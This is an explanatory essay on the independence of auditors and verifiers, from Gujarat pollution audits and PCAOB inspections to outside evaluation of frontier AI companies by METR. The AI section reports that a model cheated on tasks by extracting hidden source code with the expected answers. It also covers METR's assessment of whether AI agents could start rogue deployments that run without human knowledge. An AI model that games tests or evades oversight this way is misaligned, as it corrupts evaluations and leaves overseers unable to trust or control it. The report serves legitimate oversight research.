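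The plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

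The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times.

### Which change made the difference?

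We cannot tell from the experiment which part of the new scheme mattered, because every plant in the scheme got the whole package. The researchers had only 473 plants, too few to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a firm known for leniency would have kept winning work despite occasional repeat measurements. If the researchers had assigned auditors and raised their fees but never checked their work, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings, or taken bribes.

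The timing suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped. When they began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, although it had been falling. But the researchers did not randomise the start date, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients.

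The result is strong evidence that incentives matter, but it does not show that changing who pays the verifier would be enough. It also comes from a setting where an engineer can take a second water sample ten days later and get a fairly clear answer, whereas nobody could have rechecked Enron's valuation of a ten-year electricity contract that way.

### Can a biased verifier be sincere?

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but most accountants who approve doubtful accounts probably believe they are being fair. In 2000 a representative of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told the SEC that its members "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

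In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues accept that many auditors are sincere but argue that sincerity does not protect them from bias. They suggest that an auditor might let a borderline practice pass one year and a slightly worse one the next, because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake. After a few years, the auditor could be helping to hide a clear violation. They present this as a theory and support it with other researchers' experiments.

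*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for, using 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five imaginary cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an investor thinking of buying into it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

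This difference appeared even though no real client was involved and the auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor bias, and the auditors had all recently come from Andersen. Those working for the company also gave more favourable figures when they valued the disputed items themselves, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The next experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four. One person played the buyer of a company, one the seller, and each had an agent. After advising their own side, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts, so they had a reason to be impartial. Sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them, but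 thought it explained only about $1 million of that gap.

The researchers also varied how agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their side's gains, and some could hope for future business. The type of payment had no detectable effect on the private estimates, but with only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and the bias appeared again. Agents who never met their client seemed somewhat less biased, but this too could have been chance.

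These results are better evidence that a shared outlook influences verifiers than that payment does. They suggest that a fixed fee is not enough to keep a verifier impartial if the verifier still works for one side. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises a related worry that auditors of AI companies may fear losing future work or access.

But the agents started as advocates, which auditors are not supposed to be. The experiments are therefore closer to Andersen's work as both adviser and auditor to Enron than to an ordinary audit.

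### Which factory auditors report more violations?

Many Western brands send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing company in 66 countries. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Teams with better-trained or more experienced members also reported more, although each extra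 year of experience added less than the one before.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories do not explain these figures. But nobody assigned the payer at random. A factory might, for example, start paying for its own audits at about the time it improved. The researchers also didn't know how many violations there really were, so a team that reported more may have been more observant or just fussier. In Gujarat, the second set of measurements made it possible to tell whether reports were accurate.

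The effect of payment looks much smaller here than the effect of the whole package in Gujarat. One reason may be that brands, which pay for many of these audits, don't always want bad news either. The count could also miss the worst effects of payment, since one missing serious violation might matter more than several missing minor ones. Human Rights Watch reports that auditors hired by suppliers were asked to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones by phone or email rather than in the report.

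### The case for letting the auditee pay

The traditional defence of this arrangement is that a verifier's reputation is its main asset. Investors take an audit seriously only if they trust the auditor, so a firm that approves bad accounts for one client makes its reports less valuable to all the others. Large firms should be especially careful, because they have more clients to lose. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

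The argument works better for firms than for the people in them, whose careers can depend on a single client, as some did at Andersen. Moore and colleagues' 2006 review found inconclusive evidence on whether larger firms resist pressure better. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but the review found only indirect evidence that this makes audits worse.

Another defence is that other payers have biases too. The buyers' agents in the 2010 experiment undervalued the company by about as much as the sellers' agents overvalued it, so an auditor hired by a would-be buyer might be too harsh. Asking investors to pay also has a practical problem. They all benefit from an audit whoever pays for it, so each would rather leave the bill to the others.

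The evidence on whether high consulting fees bias auditors is mixed. The 2006 review lists three studies that suggest they do and six that cast doubt on this. Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers use indirect measures. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that where auditors earned relatively more from other services, companies more often made adjustments to profit that managers can influence, and more often only just met profit forecasts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) took better account of how well each company was performing and found no systematic evidence of bias. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that clients later had to correct their accounts more often if they had bought certain unspecified services, but less often if they had bought tax advice.

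Companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts, so these studies cannot settle whether the fees cause bias. Clients also chose and paid all the auditors in these studies, so even a finding that the fees have no effect would not show that such auditors are as strict as those chosen by someone else.

Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because some agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared one agency of each kind and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

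Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued that reformers should collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson was right that the fee studies do not justify a particular reform, but better studies of existing audits will not help much if nearly all auditors work under the same arrangement. It is better to try alternatives on a small scale, as Gujarat did.

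### Other ways to choose and pay

**Mandatory rotation** is the smallest change. The company still pays its auditor but must replace it every few years. This limits how close the two can become, and a new auditor has no past approvals to defend. American law requires only the partner in charge to rotate, not the firm.

The drawback of rotation is that a new auditor has to learn the business from the beginning and may miss things an experienced one would notice. According to the 2006 review, the evidence on whether rotation improves audits is mixed. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Auditors there still needed new clients, and a reputation for leniency would have helped to attract them. The review proposes fixed terms of perhaps five years, during which the company may not dismiss the auditor, followed by a change of firm.

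**Having insurers pay for audits** would take the choice of auditor away from the company. Under a proposal by Joshua Ronen (2002), a company would buy insurance against claims that its accounts were wrong, and the insurer would hire the auditor. An insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to want a strict audit, and a high premium would warn investors. The 2006 review recommends the idea but cites no trial of it. Insurers would care mainly about losses they had to cover, so a policy limit of $100 million would give them little reason to worry about damage above that amount. They might also compete for customers by promising easy audits.

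**Public inspectors** do not depend on the auditee for fees, but they can still be captured in other ways, as the FAA's experience with Boeing shows. Short and colleagues cite research in which government inspectors who had continuing relationships with companies imposed milder penalties. Governments also have to pay for enough inspectors. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, and the state's High Court introduced private audits because it thought public inspections were failing.

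A government can also choose a verifier without paying for it. Some American companies that break the law avoid prosecution by agreeing to hire a monitor the government appoints, according to *Out of Site Out of Mind*.

**Central assignment** has the best experimental support, although it was tested only as part of the Gujarat package. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. The researchers had raised the money for the auditors' fees, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or public funds. They suggest longer assignments for complex businesses, where changing auditors every year would waste a lot of time. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that public appointment can cause delays and that private auditors may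 get less access than officials would.

India has since adopted random assignment of environmental auditors nationally, at least on paper. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require it but leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause still refers to audits assigned by the project owner, so it is unclear how far the requirement extends. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

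Even a well-designed scheme may weaken over time. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who recheck the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

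## Who checks the auditors?

Investors who read a financial audit report can't repeat the auditor's work the way the engineers in Gujarat did. Nearly every company gets a clean report in standard wording, which looks the same whether the auditor did a lot of work or very little. Later events also reveal little about how well the auditor worked. If 95 of 100 companies have sound accounts, an auditor who approves all 100 without opening the books will be right 95 times.

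Economists call an audit a *credence good*, a service whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for care they cannot see, so careful auditors may lose work to cheaper, careless ones. Someone has to read the auditors' working papers to tell them apart.

### From peer review to public inspection

Until 2002, American accounting firms checked each other. Under a scheme that their professional institute set up in 1977, each large auditor had another firm review its procedures and some of its working papers every three years. A few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed it and given it a clean report.

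The scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation that writes auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and punishes misconduct. Audit firms do not choose or pay their inspectors. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, and the SEC must approve both the fee and the budget, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026).

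The act also tried to make auditors less dependent on their clients. It bars them from selling audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, computer system design and several other services, but they can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. That committee, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.

The act also requires the company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its accounts, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. Managers must assess the company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls.

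### What inspectors look at

The PCAOB conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects most others at least once every three years. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors select some audits at random and others for their risk, and firms have no say in the choice. Of the audits inspected at the largest firms in 2019, 71% were chosen for risk, 22% at random and 7% to study a particular topic across firms, according to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body.

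Inspectors review selected parts of an audit, choosing areas that are complex or often go wrong. They read the working papers and interview the audit team. If they think something is missing, the firm can explain or produce more documents. If the inspectors are still not satisfied, they describe the problem in writing, and the firm may reply.

The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. A *Part I.A deficiency* means that the auditor signed the audit report without enough evidence to support it, whether or not the accounts were wrong. If the supermarket chain's auditor never checked the stock in its warehouses, inspectors would call the audit deficient even if all the stock was there.

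Inspectors often could not find out whether the tins were there, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published, and have no direct access to its managers or books. They can therefore catch an auditor who failed to check something, but a forgery that fooled a careful auditor will probably fool them too.

The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection but does not name the companies whose audits were deficient, so shareholders cannot tell from it whether their own company's audit was deficient. The law also keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but investors may choose an auditor without knowing about a serious weakness the PCAOB has already found.

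### How often audits fall short

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies at the six largest firms. The first four firms in the table, known as the Big Four, audit about 80% of the US stock market by value.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
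| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| *Big Four together* | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

The share of Big Four audits in which inspectors found faults rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Across all inspected firms, the share was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It was higher for audits of brokers, at 66% of those examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

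Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so these figures don't show what share of all audits is deficient. The rate can also change when the audits don't, if inspectors pick a different mix. Suppose they find deficiencies in 30% of risky audits and 10% of others. In 2018 they chose 85% of their sample for risk, which would give an overall rate of 27%. In 2019 they chose 71% for risk, which would give about 24%, even though no auditor had improved.

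### Do inspections improve audits?

Researchers have trouble finding a comparison group in the United States, because every firm there that audits listed companies is open to inspection. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found one abroad, where some governments, including China's, did not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those whose clients had listed shares in the US.

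Before inspections began, audits were similar in countries that now allow them and countries that refuse them. Afterwards, auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the earlier similarity makes it more likely that inspections caused these changes.

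In the US, some auditors left the market rather than face inspection. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). These firms tended to have worse reviews than those that stayed, and the auditors who took over their clients were more likely to warn that a client might fail.

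DeFond and Lennox (2017) later studied audits of internal controls. After inspectors found more deficiencies in these audits, audit firms more often gave bad reports on controls to clients whose accounts did contain errors. They also charged higher fees. Both results are consistent with auditors doing more work, but none of these studies could measure how many errors auditors still missed.

The extra work is expensive for small companies. The act's rules on internal controls at first applied only to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and below this threshold. Compliance roughly doubled small companies' audit fees and lowered their market value, although it also led them to report profits more cautiously. The study is strong evidence about the cost of the rules on controls, but it does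 not measure the cost of inspections.

Inspections can also lead auditors to produce paperwork for its own sake. Since inspectors judge the file, an auditor can get a better result by documenting more without understanding the company any better. Power described the same behaviour in auditees.

### The PCAOB since 2025

The PCAOB depends on the SEC, though not on the firms it inspects. In July 2025 its chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC then replaced every board member except George Botic, the acting chair. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, took office in February 2026. Also in 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part.

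The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the chair's pay by 52%, as Atkins (2026) told Congress. Atkins called the budget decision "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms (CFO Brew, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*, 2026). Critics had long complained that board members earned far more than officials at agencies such as the SEC. In November the board adopted a smaller 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

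PCAOB enforcement slowed after Williams left. The board completed 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, 31 of them before Williams' departure (Cornerstone Research, *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*). In August 2026 it planned to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). But in November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026).

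The new board has also loosened QC 1000, the standard for the routines that audit firms use to maintain the quality of their work. The previous board adopted it in 2024. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, voted against it. She agreed that deficiency rates were "troublingly high" but thought the standard needed more work (Peirce, 2024). Audit firms objected to its cost.

In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) dropped its requirement that the largest firms have an outsider oversee their quality controls. Under the amended standard, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to look for it in others only if the deficiency could have left the auditor's conclusion wrong or without enough evidence. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the changes on 2 November and that the standard takes effect on 15 December.

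### Is the fall to 8% real?

George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much in 2025 as their inspection reports suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds that luck explains the fall in their deficiency rate from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Inspectors may instead have chosen safer audits or judged them less strictly.

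Kramer suspects that the new board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this explanation is speculative. Audit firms see a draft report and can object to the board, then ask the SEC to review the board's decision. The final reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, but the one on EY, whose rate fell furthest, is dated 22 July. Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work for EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, and neither agency has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about the firm.

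The new board can't explain most of EY's improvement. On 1 October 2025, four months before Logothetis took office, EY forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). A week earlier, Botic had said that early results for the six largest firms showed fewer serious deficiencies than in 2024. Inspectors may already have become more lenient that summer, after losing their chair, but EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

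Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would show whether anyone removed findings, but the law keeps the drafts secret. Kramer points out that a company's audit committee can ask its auditor for the drafts, and that Congress could probably demand them.

### Inspecting the firm instead of its audits

Future deficiency rates may be hard to compare with these because inspections may change. Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality-control systems, because a weakness in training or staffing can spoil many audits at once. In the summer of 2026, PCAOB staff suggested that inspectors might examine only 10 to 25 randomly chosen audits at a large, lower-risk firm, plus some chosen for risk, and might rely partly on the firm's own tests of its controls. The board has not adopted these ideas.

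If 8% of a firm's audits are deficient, a random sample of 10 has a 43% chance of missing all of them, and a sample of 25 has a 12% chance. Choosing audits by risk would improve the odds of finding one. A firm can keep excellent records of its quality controls and still do poor audits, so inspectors who look mainly at those controls also need to review enough individual audits to notice.

### Breast implants and the limits of accreditation

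Certifiers also have a second layer of checking, called *accreditation*. An accreditation body checks whether a certifier is competent and impartial, partly by watching its staff at work. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete for clients. Accreditors from other countries evaluate that body, so the system still relies on peer review at the top.

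Under European law, private companies certify many medical devices, and national authorities choose and supervise those companies. One of them, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

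TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. They checked its procedures and files, but never tested an implant or examined its business records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland replied, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before visits.

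In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence of a problem. A supervisor who checked whether TÜV Rheinland had followed the rules might therefore have found nothing wrong. An EU law passed that year requires certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices during the visit.

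### Suing the auditor

Courts provide another check, because an auditor who may have to compensate investors has a reason to be careful. Courts can also order a company to hand over its books and question its managers under oath, which PCAOB inspectors cannot do. But few lawsuits begin until someone has lost money, and many investors who relied on a bad audit have no legal claim.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that an auditor had carelessly approved. New York's highest court ruled that the auditor did not owe the lender damages for carelessness alone, partly because one mistake could otherwise lead to unlimited claims from people the auditor had never heard of. Britain's House of Lords ruled similarly in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) that auditors do not normally owe a duty of care to individual investors who use the accounts to decide whether to buy shares.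 American shareholders can sue under federal securities law, but they usually have to show that the auditor knew the accounts were false or recklessly ignored the signs.

The fear of unlimited claims is reasonable. Four firms audit most large companies, so a judgment that bankrupted one would leave many companies with little choice of auditor. Germany caps auditors' liability, and after the Wirecard scandal it raised the cap for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company from €4 million to €16 million. The new cap is still less than 1% of the €1.9 billion that Wirecard could not find, but the cap does not apply if the auditor was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

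## What can outside auditors of AI companies check today?

Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI auditing is too new to have an agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Few organisations can do the work, and an AI company can usually decide what auditors may see.

A company's safety claims may be about what a model can do, whether the safeguards around it work, or whether the company follows its own safety policy. Outsiders can test a model's abilities directly, but they usually have to learn about internal safeguards and decisions from the company's documents and staff.

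### What a model can do

An evaluator tests a model's abilities by giving it tasks and scoring the results. This requires little more than an *API*, a connection through which a program sends requests to the model. To test for dangerous abilities, the evaluator also needs a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

METR, an American nonprofit, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, and let it read the reasoning that the model writes before answering. OpenAI also updated its written answers to METR's questions.

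METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

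Companies can quickly change the scores they report for their own models. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, its blog post first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. Within hours, OpenAI changed this to 2% and lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4% (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of how the available model performed. The new figures may well have been more accurate, but readers could not tell from the post.

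Evaluators also rely on *attestation*, a statement by the auditee or a third party that something is true. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR had access to the model for four weeks before its release. It did not assess whether people could misuse the model or whether the model reliably pursued the goals its developers intended.

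### Whether the safeguards work

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, training that teaches a model to refuse them, and systems that monitor what AI agents do inside the company. Outsiders can attack the public safeguards with the tricks criminals would use, but they have to trust that the system they attacked is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company can alter a system's risks without changing the model, by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. A company may also give particular customers or its own staff versions with different guardrails.

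Safeguards inside the company are harder to examine. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could start one on a small scale, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR tested the models itself but depended on the companies for much of what it knew about their monitoring. It also used results from an exercise at Anthropic in which testers looked for weaknesses from the inside.

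### Whether the company follows its own policy

Large AI developers have published policies that commit them to extra precautions when a model's capabilities cross a stated threshold. To check whether a company has followed its policy, an auditor needs internal reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

METR has done some of this work at Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. The report also drew on internal tests and monitoring data. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not examine whether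 Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Anthropic published a risk report in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

METR could compare Anthropic's public report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's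 best estimate, but readers needed the private version to see how much uncertainty it left out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the investigation, or roughly half a year's work for one person. It held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

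METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Anthropic's score on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

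An outsider could not have reached this result from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models are consistent with one jump in otherwise steady progress. That explanation fails once the internal models are included.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

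Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could worsen the risk METR was assessing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, can't see it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

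### Who controls publication?

METR's projects in 2026 gave companies different degrees of control over what it published.

| Project | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Internal models; non-public information on AI use and monitoring | Could redact its own information, or leave without any announcement before approving its release; could not veto the report |
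| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, with and without guardrails; written answers | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post |
| Anthropic, August–October | Internal data, a private risk report and staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |

METR says it did not change any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's request, and that both sides understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on such information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

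METR also acknowledged that companies could leave the pilot quietly, so the public might never have learned that one had withdrawn. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies made it less willing to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism of a company that can refuse to work with it again.

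In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six of them received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

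Auditors who work inside a company can ask more questions but may grow too close to its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he fears that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The experiments on shared outlook described earlier give this fear some support, although nobody has tested it on AI auditors.

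### Four levels of AI audit

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to one system and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
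| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, computing records and interviews | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and decisions | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Nobody has found a way to cheat that well-funded experts haven't thought of | Several million dollars a year |

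At AAL-1, an auditor can discover that a model writes working attack code or that a safeguard fails in an obvious way, but cannot detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but would probably miss a secret training run. At AAL-3, the auditor would track the company's computing power to find such runs. AAL-4 would apply when the auditor must assume that the company, or a state, is trying hard to cheat.

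In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for the most capable AI systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

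METR's work at Anthropic went beyond AAL-1 in some ways, since it lasted eleven weeks and included interviews and computing records. But it focused on one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also test safeguards and look more broadly at company practices.

The levels are useful because they force auditors to state their assumptions. But none has a stated detection probability, so a buyer cannot tell how much extra safety an AAL-2 audit would provide for the money. Several co-authors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, although that doesn't make their analysis wrong.

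### The companies' view

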